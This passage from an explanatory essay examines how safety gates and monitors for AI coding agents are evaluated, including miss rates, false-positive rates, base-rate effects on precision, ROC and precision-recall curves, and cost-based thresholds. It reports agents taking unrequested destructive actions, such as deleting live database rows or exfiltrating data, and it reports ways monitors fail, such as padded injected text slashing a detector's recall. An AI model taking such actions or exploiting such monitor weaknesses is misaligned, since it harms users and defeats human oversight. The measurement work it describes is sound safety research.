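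Anthropic used a model in this way to compare auto mode with manual approval. The model graded sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The separate scales distinguish harm the agent caused on its own initiative from harm the user asked for. A severity of 7 corresponds to something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged all of these sessions, so neither percentage describes ordinary use.

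An executable rule avoids the judge's inconsistency by checking the record of a run for specific facts, such as whether a certain file is gone. Qu and colleagues compared their rules with a human annotator's labels on 50 runs. The rules flagged every run that the annotator considered overeager, but 24% of the runs they flagged were ones the annotator did not consider overeager. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which a rule was automatically satisfied because the record of the final files was empty. If labels for single actions had the same flaw, a perfect gate would appear to miss 24% of the actions labelled unsafe.

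Rules also miss violations that their authors didn't anticipate. In nine of the benchmark's 24 types of scenario, no rule fired. Qu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the rules, for example where the agent overstepped only in what it said. The automatic checker released with SABER, a benchmark of coding tasks, combines rules with a language model. It reported harm where there was none, so *Shall We Approve?* had to revise it.

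Where an organization has a formal access policy, software called a policy engine can compute the label. Jing and colleagues took 1,594 requests from public examples for two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cedar. The engines apply a policy exactly as written, but a written policy can be stricter or vaguer than its authors intended. When the researchers translated their own 50 scenarios into formal rules, two cases that the experts had judged lawful were undecidable because the surviving approval did not restate who had issued it.

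Finally, an evaluator can generate actions that are meant to be unsafe and label them accordingly, but OSGuard shows why someone should check those labels. Its benchmark includes 105 proposals from a model asked for subtly unsafe ones, and annotators judged 17 of them unrelated rather than unsafe. Of 112 proposals generated without that instruction, they judged 19 unsafe. Labels based only on the instruction would have been wrong for about one in six proposals in each group.

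### What a few wrong labels do to the rates

Suppose an evaluator collects 10,000 actions and assumes they are all safe. If the classifier blocks 40 of them, its false-positive rate appears to be 40/10,000, or 0.4%, and its precision appears to be zero, because every block counts as a mistake.

A reviewer then examines the 40 blocked actions and finds that 10 were unsafe. That leaves 30 false positives among 9,990 safe actions, a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. Precision in the sample is 10/40, or 25%. Ten wrong labels, one in every thousand, had raised the gate's measured false-positive rate by a third and caused all of its correct blocks to be counted as false positives.

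Checking only the blocked actions takes little work, but it leaves the other 9,960 unexamined. If 2 of those were unsafe, the gate caught 10 of 12 unsafe actions, a recall of 83%. If 10 were unsafe, recall was only 50%. The false-positive rate would be about 0.3% in both cases. Presuming that actions are safe is therefore good enough for estimating a rough false-positive rate, at least when someone reviews the blocks, but to measure misses, evaluators need a set of actions they know to be unsafe.

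### Anthropic's three test sets

The first set is the 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees that gave the 0.4% false-positive rate. Anthropic does not say how it labeled them. If it assumed they were all safe, the true rate may be slightly lower. With one unsafe action per 1,000, as in the running example, the sample would contain about 10 unsafe calls, and the gate would have correctly blocked about 8 of them. About 32 of the 40 blocks would then be false positives. The sample also comes from employees at one AI company, and people elsewhere may run different commands.

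Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on 52 real overeager actions, found in sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work and someone has to notice and record it.

This method leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If an employee approved a harmful command out of habit and never discovered the damage, that command isn't in the set. The set also lacks actions whose harm was slow to appear or fell on someone outside the project. These missing cases are probably harder than average for the classifier, because a model may also miss an action that looks routine to a person. If so, auto mode's miss rate on all overeager actions is higher than 17%. On the other hand, people may flag an action afterwards because of consequences that the classifier could not have foreseen,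 which would make the 52 actions in the set unusually hard. The missing cases seem the bigger problem, given how many planted commands testers approved, but Anthropic's data don't show which effect is larger.

Anthropic also used this set of 52 actions to design the gate. It tuned the classifier's first stage on them and used them to compare different inputs before deciding to remove the agent's prose and the tool outputs. A design chosen for doing well on certain examples tends to do somewhat worse on new ones, which is another reason to suspect that 17% is too low.

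A few labels can noticeably change the miss rate in a set with only about 9 misses. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved the question of whether the user had consented, which is what reviewers are most likely to disagree about. If a second reviewer decided that the user had authorized 3 of the 9, the miss rate would fall from 9/52 (17%) to 6/49 (12%). Three wrong labels among the 10,000 ordinary calls would hardly change the false-positive rate.

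The third set consists of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration, many of them disguised. They include web requests that carry sensitive data, pushes of code to untrusted servers, and passwords embedded in web addresses. The gate missed 5.7% of them. Chance affects this rate much less than it affects a rate based on 52 cases. But the cases are artificial and cover only one kind of harm, and adding more like them would not change that.

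### Recall on other synthetic tests

OpenAI relied on synthetic cases to measure recall because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review's recall was 90.3% on the overeager cases of Trębacz and colleagues, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. On prompt injection, its recall was 99.3% for three selected categories and 90.2% across all categories. A reader who saw only the first figure would think Auto-review missed fewer than 1 in 100 attacks, when it missed about 1 in 10, though some of those misses were disputable.

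Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks that Anthropic had not written. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to make three datasets, which covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

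Apollo then retested the gate on attacks it had held back. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the changes did more than patch the examples Anthropic had seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Apollo had shared as well as the held-back ones, so it doesn't measure performance on new attacks alone. If the old gate also missed 12% of the held-back attacks, the new one would miss about 8% of them (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%).

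| Gate | Unsafe actions tested | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, before and after changes | Apollo's synthetic attacks, shared and held-out | 12%, then 7% | Anthropic |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
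| Auto-review | Synthetic injections, selected categories | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Synthetic injections, all categories | 9.8% | Trębacz and colleagues |

In this table, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but the two gates judged different actions, so these rates don't show which is better at catching them. OpenAI generated its cases, while Anthropic's came from accidents in real work, and a generated case may make the danger more obvious. The companies also labeled their cases separately, and they may disagree about what a user's request permits. The 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks isn't evidence of progress from the 17% either, because those attacks are deliberate and the 52 overeager actions are not. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions, which shows how much the rate can depend on the choice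 of actions.

The mix of cases in a test set can reverse the ranking of two gates even when everyone agrees on the labels. Suppose gate A misses 5% of exfiltration attempts and 20% of overeager actions, while gate B is worse on both, at 6% and 25%. If A's developer uses a test set with 10% exfiltration attempts and 90% overeager actions, A's miss rate is 18.5%. If B's developer uses the opposite mix, B's miss rate is 7.9%, so B appears to miss less than half as many as A.

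Testing both gates on the same cases would solve this, but that can be hard to arrange. *Ajar* tried to test several defenses on the same calls. It could test auto mode only inside Claude Code, where Claude Code's own model had to issue each call, and the model never issued some of them. Auto mode was therefore scored on fewer calls than the other defenses. If the model avoided the most plainly dangerous calls, for example, auto mode's score leaves out the calls that were easiest to block.

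Testing two products on identical attacks can also fail to isolate their gates. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against both products. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models rarely followed the attacker's instructions even without the checks, so auto mode had almost no attacks to block. The attack success rate against Codex fell by more than two-thirds with Auto-review on, though Codex's sandbox may account for some of that drop. The results are useful for choosing between the two products, but they don't show which gate has the higher recall.

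### The choice of safe examples

False-positive rates depend just as much on which safe examples the evaluator chooses. The clearest evidence comes from prompt-injection detectors, which scan what an agent reads instead of what it proposes to do. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of these detectors on ordinary text and on the outputs of agents' tools. To ensure the tool outputs were harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker or language model involved.

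A detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. The flagged tool outputs contained no instructions. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

Some detectors had the opposite problem. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but only 0.9% of AgentDojo's outputs and none of τ-bench's. ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of ordinary text overall, so Sentinel looks much worse on that measure, but it would disrupt an agent far less.

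Formatting seems to explain part of this. When Liu removed the markup from software documentation, PIGuard's false-positive rate on it fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Tool outputs are full of field names and brackets that rarely appear in emails. Detectors that flagged many outputs in one agent benchmark, AgentDojo, also tended to flag many in the other, τ-bench, so results from a similar setting are somewhat useful. But a detector's rates could differ greatly between the two. Prismor, for example, flagged 6.5% of outputs in AgentDojo and 46.2% in τ-bench.

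OSGuard reports a similar pattern for guards that judge actions. The best guard overall, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right about every action from ordinary desktop tasks but only 50% of those from tasks where the researchers had planted a hazard, such as a file that a careless agent would overwrite. Annotators had labeled all 49 ordinary actions as allowed, so a guard that allowed everything would also have scored 100% on them.

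Auto mode's false-positive rate varies in the same way. It was 0.4% on Anthropic's everyday traffic and 19.8% in Ji and colleagues' stress test, where the safe actions closely resembled forbidden ones. In *Shall We Approve?*, auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins, though with an OpenAI model as its classifier. The rate should be closer to Anthropic's figure for an agent that mostly runs tests and installs packages, while the stress test may be a better guide for one that mostly deletes branches and restarts services.

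## What the scores mean when unsafe actions are rare

Almost every action a gate reviews is safe, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives. In the running example, about five of every six blocks are mistakes, even though both of the gate's rates look good.

### From two rates to precision

When 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe, the gate's precision is 83/483, or 17%. If 1 in 100 were unsafe, the same gate would block 830 of 1,000 unsafe actions and 396 of 99,000 safe ones, so its precision would be 830/1,226, or 68%. If 1 in 10,000 were unsafe, it would block about 8 of 10 unsafe actions and 400 of 99,990 safe ones, and its precision would be 2%.

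Bayes' rule, the theorem for reversing a conditional probability, gives the general formula. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of all actions that are both unsafe and blocked is *b* × *r*, and the share that are both safe and blocked is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Therefore:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In the running example this is 0.00083 / (0.00083 + 0.003996), or 17%.

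The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before the gate runs, the odds that an action is unsafe are 1 to 999. A block multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, which is 0.83/0.004, or about 208, so they become 208 to 999, or roughly 1 to 5. A block is strong evidence that an action is unsafe, but the starting odds are so low that the action is still probably safe. Most of this gate's blocks are correct only if the base rate is above about 0.5%.

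Improving recall would barely raise precision. A gate that caught all 100 unsafe actions and still blocked 400 safe ones would have a precision of 20%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise precision to 29%, and cutting it to about 0.08% would raise precision to 50%. For the same reason, uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the precision estimate, which is 18% if the gate misses 10% of unsafe actions and 15% if it misses 30%.

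The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. This assumption holds by construction if an evaluator only reweights the same test set. It may fail for a new group of users, whose safe actions may be easier or harder to judge. The base rate in real use is also usually unknown, and estimating it is a separate problem.

### Accuracy and other single scores

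Several common scores each combine the four outcomes into one number. The table gives these scores for the gate in the running example at five base rates.

| Unsafe share | Accuracy | Accuracy if everything is allowed | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.3% | 50% | 91.3% | 99.5% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 97.9% | 90% | 91.3% | 95.8% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
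| 1% | 99.43% | 99% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 99.58% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 17.2% | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.01% | 99.60% | 99.99% | 91.3% | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0.13 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a gate that allows everything again has higher accuracy than the gate in the running example (99.9% versus 99.58%). Compared with allowing everything, each correct block removes one error and each false block adds one. A gate is therefore more accurate than one that allows everything only if more than half of its blocks are correct, no matter how harmful the actions it stops are.

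Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true-negative rate. It doesn't depend on the base rate, and a gate that allows everything scores only 50%. But it gives both rates equal weight, even though a percentage point of the true-negative rate represents far more actions than a point of recall when unsafe actions are rare. A gate with the two rates swapped would catch 99.6% of unsafe actions and block 17% of safe ones, and its balanced accuracy would also be 91.3%. In 100,000 actions it would block almost 17,000 safe ones, and its precision would be 0.6%.

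F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of misses. A gate that allows everything scores zero. Because F1 depends on precision, it falls from 0.91 to 0.04 in the table even though the gate stays the same.

Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the labels and the verdicts, with unsafe and blocked coded as 1 and safe and allowed as 0. Writing TP, FP, TN and FN for the four outcomes, it is:

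(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

This score counts all four outcomes and is about zero for a gate whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels. Like F1, it shifts with the base rate, though less steeply when unsafe actions are rare, so neither score can be compared across test sets with different shares of unsafe actions.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how F1 can mislead. It tests whether models can predict from an agent's early steps that the agent will end up doing something unethical. On its 1,000 action sequences, half of them unethical, Gemma3-27B scored an F1 of 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. With unethical sequences at 8%, Gemma's precision was 35% and GPT-5.4's was 100%. Gemma missed fewer unethical sequences (14% against 31%), so either model could be the better choice, but their F1 scores are too close to show how much they differ.

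Another model, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B, had an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is what a monitor would score on balanced data by flagging everything. GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 0.455, but its precision was 90% at a rate of 8% unethical sequences, although it missed 62% of them. The 8% figure is a rough stand-in for how often agents misbehave, since it comes from the share of malicious requests that people send to chatbots.

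Shire and Kim (2026) make a similar point about prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained two detectors, based on the small language models DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, and both had an F1 above 0.98 on a test set that was 53% attacks. They then calculated the precision each would have if attacks were rarer. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the running example.

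| Share of attacks or unsafe actions | DeBERTa-v3 | DistilBERT | Gate in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.3% | 81.3% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 28.4% | 67.7% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

The gate has the highest precision in every row, even though it misses 17% of unsafe actions. DeBERTa-v3 caught over 98% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is two and a half times the gate's. The detectors and the gate are built for different tasks, so this comparison only illustrates how the false-positive rate affects precision.

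Even the 7.0% may be optimistic, because it is based on ordinary harmless text. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 31.4% of harmless text about security and related topics, taken from public collections. If all safe traffic were like that, its precision with 0.1% attacks would be about 0.3%. Shire and Kim designed this set to provoke false positives, so real traffic should usually fall between it and ordinary text.

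### Axelsson on intrusion detection

In computer security, this argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 article based on a 1999 conference paper. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson's opening example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

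The article applies this to intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs for signs of an attack. Its example is a small site with a few dozen workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects about 10 records, so about 20 records in a million show signs of an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002%. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

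Even if the system caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be genuine. With recall at 70% and the same false-positive rate, 58% would be genuine. But if the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so at that rate the officer would get about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones each day.

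Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks. Several systems with published results had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for this imagined site, though a few came close to the requirement.

When a detector raises no alarm, on the other hand, it is almost always right, whatever its recall, because there are so few intrusions to miss. The same is true when a gate allows an action. In the running example, only 17 of the 99,517 allowed actions are unsafe, or about 1 in 5,900. Even with no gate, only 1 in 1,000 actions would be unsafe.

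Two of Axelsson's assumptions are open to question. Axelsson acknowledges that the number of intrusions was a guess. The claim that an officer would start ignoring alarms if half were false came from research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. Neither assumption affects the arithmetic, and at Axelsson's base rate, the gate in the running example would have a precision of 0.4%.

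The same difficulty has since appeared in audits of language models. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether models could detect covert manipulation in other models' answers. They found that a detector for rare manipulation either gives auditors too many false alarms or misses too many real cases, unless its false-positive rate is extremely low.

### ROC curves

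So far the gate has had one recall and one false-positive rate. Many classifiers produce a score for each action, and the developer chooses a threshold. The gate blocks any action that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually also raises the false-positive rate.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the gate blocks nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where the gate blocks everything. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe action has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

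AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers on test sets with different shares of unsafe actions. But it covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, while a practical gate can use only the lowest ones. Rates below 1% take up just a hundredth of the ROC graph's width.

Two gates with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently in practice. Suppose gate A scores 80% of unsafe actions higher than any safe action, but scores the other 20% no differently from safe actions. Gate B scores every unsafe action higher than 80% of safe actions, but scores unsafe actions no differently from the remaining 20% of safe ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. If each gate's threshold blocks 0.4% of safe actions, gate A catches 80% of unsafe actions and gate B catches 2%. If 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe, A's precision is 17% and B's is 0.5%.

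### Detectors of hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) measured how much these issues affect detectors that read the record of a finished session and alert an analyst if an attacker seems to have taken over the agent. These detectors can't prevent an action, but the arithmetic is the same as for a gate, with sessions in place of actions.

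The researchers first audited eleven published evaluations. In test sets that included normal examples alongside attacked or anomalous ones, between 16% and 86% of the examples were attacked or anomalous. None of the evaluations varied this share, and only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some work, but none of the eleven evaluations resembles a setting where attacks are rare.

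Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. One detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. It used the tools an agent had called and ten other features, such as the session's length. Its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold chosen on training data to catch 80% of attacks, it caught 77.1% of the attacks in the test set and flagged 19.2% of the safe sessions.

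About half of the test sessions were attacks, so roughly 80% of the flagged sessions were attacks. At a 2% attack rate, that share, called precision, would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. The analyst would have to read 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions to find about 15 of the 20 attacks. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision would be 0.4%.

Precision also depended on which safe sessions were used. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary safe sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", safe sessions that are more difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 if all the safe sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The precision of 0.076 came from a mix with 27% hard negatives. Predicting precision in real use therefore requires both the base rate and safe test sessions that resemble real ones.

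Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that works more like an action gate. For each action, a language model reads the user's request and the agent's previous actions, then judges whether the new action serves an aim other than the user's. On recorded sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark, its AUROC was nearly the same with Llama 3.3 70B (0.930) as with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934).

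In its actual decisions, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of safe sessions, which implies a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. The Claude version flagged 3.8%, which implies a precision of 0.320 at the same attack rate, though this estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.591). The higher precision didn't carry over to AgentDrift, where the Claude version flagged 31.3% of safe sessions and its precision was 0.054.

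The study ends with seven recommendations for evaluating such detectors:

1. Report precision at a fixed threshold and at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, along with AUROC and a version of average precision adjusted to those rates. Calculate confidence intervals from the full test set.
2. Describe the mix of safe examples behind every precision figure. Give the false-positive rate for each kind of safe example and the recall for each kind of attack.
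3. Report what share of the tool calls in the test use tools that also appeared in training, and include a test with many new tools. When the researchers hid all the tool names from the logistic regression, its false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%.
4. Choose thresholds without using the test data, and report how they perform on each test set. If new tools are likely, randomly hide tool names during training so that the detector learns to cope without them.
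5. Include a simple baseline that looks only at the text, and alter any cue that an attacker controls. Adding 1,200 characters to the text the attacker had planted cut the logistic regression's recall from 77.1% to 3.3%.
6. When testing a detector on a second benchmark, also train and test one within that benchmark, to see whether the task is learnable there. Report the results for each type of detector and each set of sessions, and state how failed attacks are labeled.
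7. Test released monitors in the same way, including their own yes-or-no decisions at a stated attack rate.

The text baseline, which only counted words and word pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, largely because sessions of different kinds came from different templates. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary safe training sessions but under 5% of attacked ones. The baseline would have excellent precision on AgentDrift even at a 2% attack rate, but on AgentDojo it ranked sessions no better than chance. A detector can therefore score well on AgentDrift without recognizing attacks, and adjusting its score for the base rate doesn't fix that.

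### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it (AUPRC), commonly calculated as average precision, depends on the base rate. Random guessing has an AUPRC of about the base rate, rather than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC. The logistic regression had an AUPRC of 0.52 with 10% attacks, 0.23 with 2% and 0.16 with 1%, while its AUROC stayed at 0.879.

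Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because people misread specificity (the true-negative rate). At 99% specificity, a classifier wrongly blocks about 1,000 of 99,900 safe actions, which is more false alarms than people might expect from such a high percentage.

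Machine learning researchers often make a broader claim, that AUPRC is the better way to compare models whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject this claim in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They used language models to help review more than 1.5 million papers, and report that authors often make the claim without a citation or attribute it to papers that don't make it.

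Their mathematical argument is about how AUROC and AUPRC count false positives. Each unsafe action's score can be used as a threshold, and each threshold has a false-positive rate. AUROC is one minus the average of these rates. AUPRC also uses these rates, but first divides each one by the share of all actions that the gate would block at that threshold. This share is smallest at high thresholds, so false positives with high scores count for more in AUPRC.

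Suppose a gate ranks ten actions from most to least suspicious, and the two unsafe ones are in second and last place. AUROC is 0.44 and average precision is 0.35. Swapping the top two actions corrects one mistake and raises AUROC to 0.50 and average precision to 0.60. Swapping the bottom two instead raises AUROC to the same 0.50, but average precision only to 0.36. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, swapping a safe action with the unsafe one ranked just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores.

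They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the classifier, not on how rare the positives are. If false positives do a lot of harm, mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most and AUPRC is suitable. If misses do much more harm, mistakes near the bottom matter most, and AUPRC gives those the least weight.

AUPRC can also favor groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, choosing changes that raised AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In the more realistic of the simulation's two versions, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar rates of positives, but AUPRC favored the higher-rate group more clearly when the rates differed more. Similarly, if shell commands were unsafe more often than web requests,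 a developer who tuned a gate for AUPRC might improve it on shell commands and neglect web requests.

Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a reader can easily overlook false positives on a ROC plot, and McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't make AUPRC the better score. For a gate that is allowed to block only a few safe actions in a thousand, the top of the ranking matters most, which is a reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC. That reason comes from the limit on false positives, so it would apply even if half the actions were unsafe. Recall at the false-positive rate the developer can accept is more useful than either score because it describes the gate that people would run.

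### When low precision is affordable

Axelsson's security officer has to investigate every alarm, so 400 false alarms mean 400 wasted investigations. An action gate usually returns a block to the agent, which can try something else. Anthropic argues that this makes auto mode's false positives tolerable. Even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if each false positive ended the session, but in practice the agent retries once and usually finds another way.

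A gate with 17% precision can still be useful, because precision is a poor measure of how much false blocks disrupt the user. If unsafe actions became ten times rarer, precision would drop from 17% to 2%, but the gate would still block about 400 safe actions in 100,000, and the user would notice almost no difference. The gate would be less beneficial, however, because it would make about 48 false blocks for every unsafe action it stopped, compared with about 5 before. If a retry takes a few seconds and the unsafe action would have deleted a database, 48 retries may still be worth it.

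The reply depends on the agent being able to recover cheaply, and there are several situations in which it can't:

- The block reaches a person. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 5,000 safe reviewed actions would have an average of twenty false blocks. Three in a row can happen much sooner, because an agent that needs a particular command may try several versions of it, as happened with the service restarts in AmPermBench. The user then has to judge a stream of mostly harmless requests, which is the situation auto mode was meant to avoid.
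- Nobody is there to ask. In the March design, a session running without a user interface ended when it reached the limit on blocks. A few false positives could then cost a whole overnight run.
- The task has no other route. Anthropic puts sending code or secrets to an outside party among the "hard denies", which a user can't approve within auto mode. If the gate wrongly applies such a rule to a transfer the user wants, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.
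- The block is final. Shire and Kim point out that a detector at the entrance to a language model stops the input from ever reaching the model, so the model has no chance to work around the mistake.

A retry can also cause harm if the agent finds a riskier way to do the same thing, and only a live run can show whether this happens.

Low precision also matters when people treat blocks as evidence. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had a denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the gate is "doing real work", but the evidence is weak. If each session had 26 reviewed actions and false blocks fell at random, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions even if no action were ever unsafe. To find out whether the denials prevented anything, someone would have to examine the blocked actions. Low precision is also a problem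 for a security team that uses blocks to decide which users or agents to investigate, because each false block would lead to a needless investigation, as it did for Axelsson's officer.

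## Setting the threshold and combining stages

A false block may waste a few seconds or a whole overnight run, so the right balance between false blocks and misses depends on how the gate is used. If the gate scores each action, the developer sets that balance by choosing the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to avoid misses can cause many false blocks. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to estimate the probability that a text was a prompt injection. At a threshold of 50%, it missed 17.1% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of harmless texts. They also chose a threshold, about 5%, that prioritized avoiding misses. On the data used to choose that threshold, GPT-5.5 missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless texts. The two results come from different parts of the data, so comparing them shows only roughly how moving the threshold changes the error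 rates.

### A threshold based on costs

Let *p* be the probability that an action is unsafe, *M* the cost of a miss and *B* the cost of a false block. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Allowing the action then has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. The gate should block when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

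The standard source for this threshold is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

Suppose a miss wastes 500 minutes of work, a little over a workday. If a false block only makes the agent retry, which takes one minute, the threshold is 1/501, or 0.2%. If a false block ends an unattended run and wastes 100 minutes, the threshold is 100/600, or 16.7%. Allowing an action with a 2% chance of being unsafe loses an expected 10 minutes in both cases. Blocking it loses an expected time of about 1 minute in the first case and 98 minutes in the second, so the gate should block the action when the agent can quickly retry and allow it when a block ends the run.

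We can use the same estimates of lost time to compare having a gate with having none. In the running example, the 100 unsafe actions would lose 50,000 minutes without a gate. With the gate, the 17 misses lose 8,500 minutes. If each of the 400 false blocks loses 1 minute, the total is 8,900 minutes. If each loses 100 minutes, the total is 48,500, so the gate is barely better than none and its developer should look for a higher threshold.

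Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rate and the harm from each type of error affect the best threshold only through one ratio. This ratio is the share of unsafe actions times the harm from a miss, divided by the share of safe actions times the harm from a false block. If unsafe actions became ten times rarer and each miss ten times more harmful, the best point on the ROC curve would hardly move.

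The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the actions scored at 2% are unsafe. A score calibrated on a test set is no longer calibrated if the base rate changes. If half the test actions were unsafe, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If one action per 1,000 is unsafe in deployment, the odds become 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. A developer using the 16.7% threshold should allow that action, but would block it if they used the unadjusted 90%. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) extends this adjustment to classifiers with more than two classes.

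A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can instead try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, does this for loan applications, where accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. With calibrated probabilities, the formula would give a threshold of 1/6. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search minimizes a weighted sum of the error rates, with the most weight on false positives for harmless requests unrelated to cybersecurity.

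Using a single threshold also means assuming that every miss does the same harm. If a false block wastes one minute and a mistaken deletion would waste 5 minutes instead of 500, the threshold for blocking rises from 0.2% to 16.7%. A gate that estimates severity as well as probability could therefore use a lower threshold for actions on a live database than for actions on a scratch file.

The loss from a block may also depend on what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adds a term for the extra future loss that blocking causes. The gate blocks only if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected loss from a false block by at least this term. If blocking doesn't change what happens later, the term is zero and the simple rule applies. Estimating the term requires running the gate with a live agent.

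### Comparing gates at the same false-positive rate

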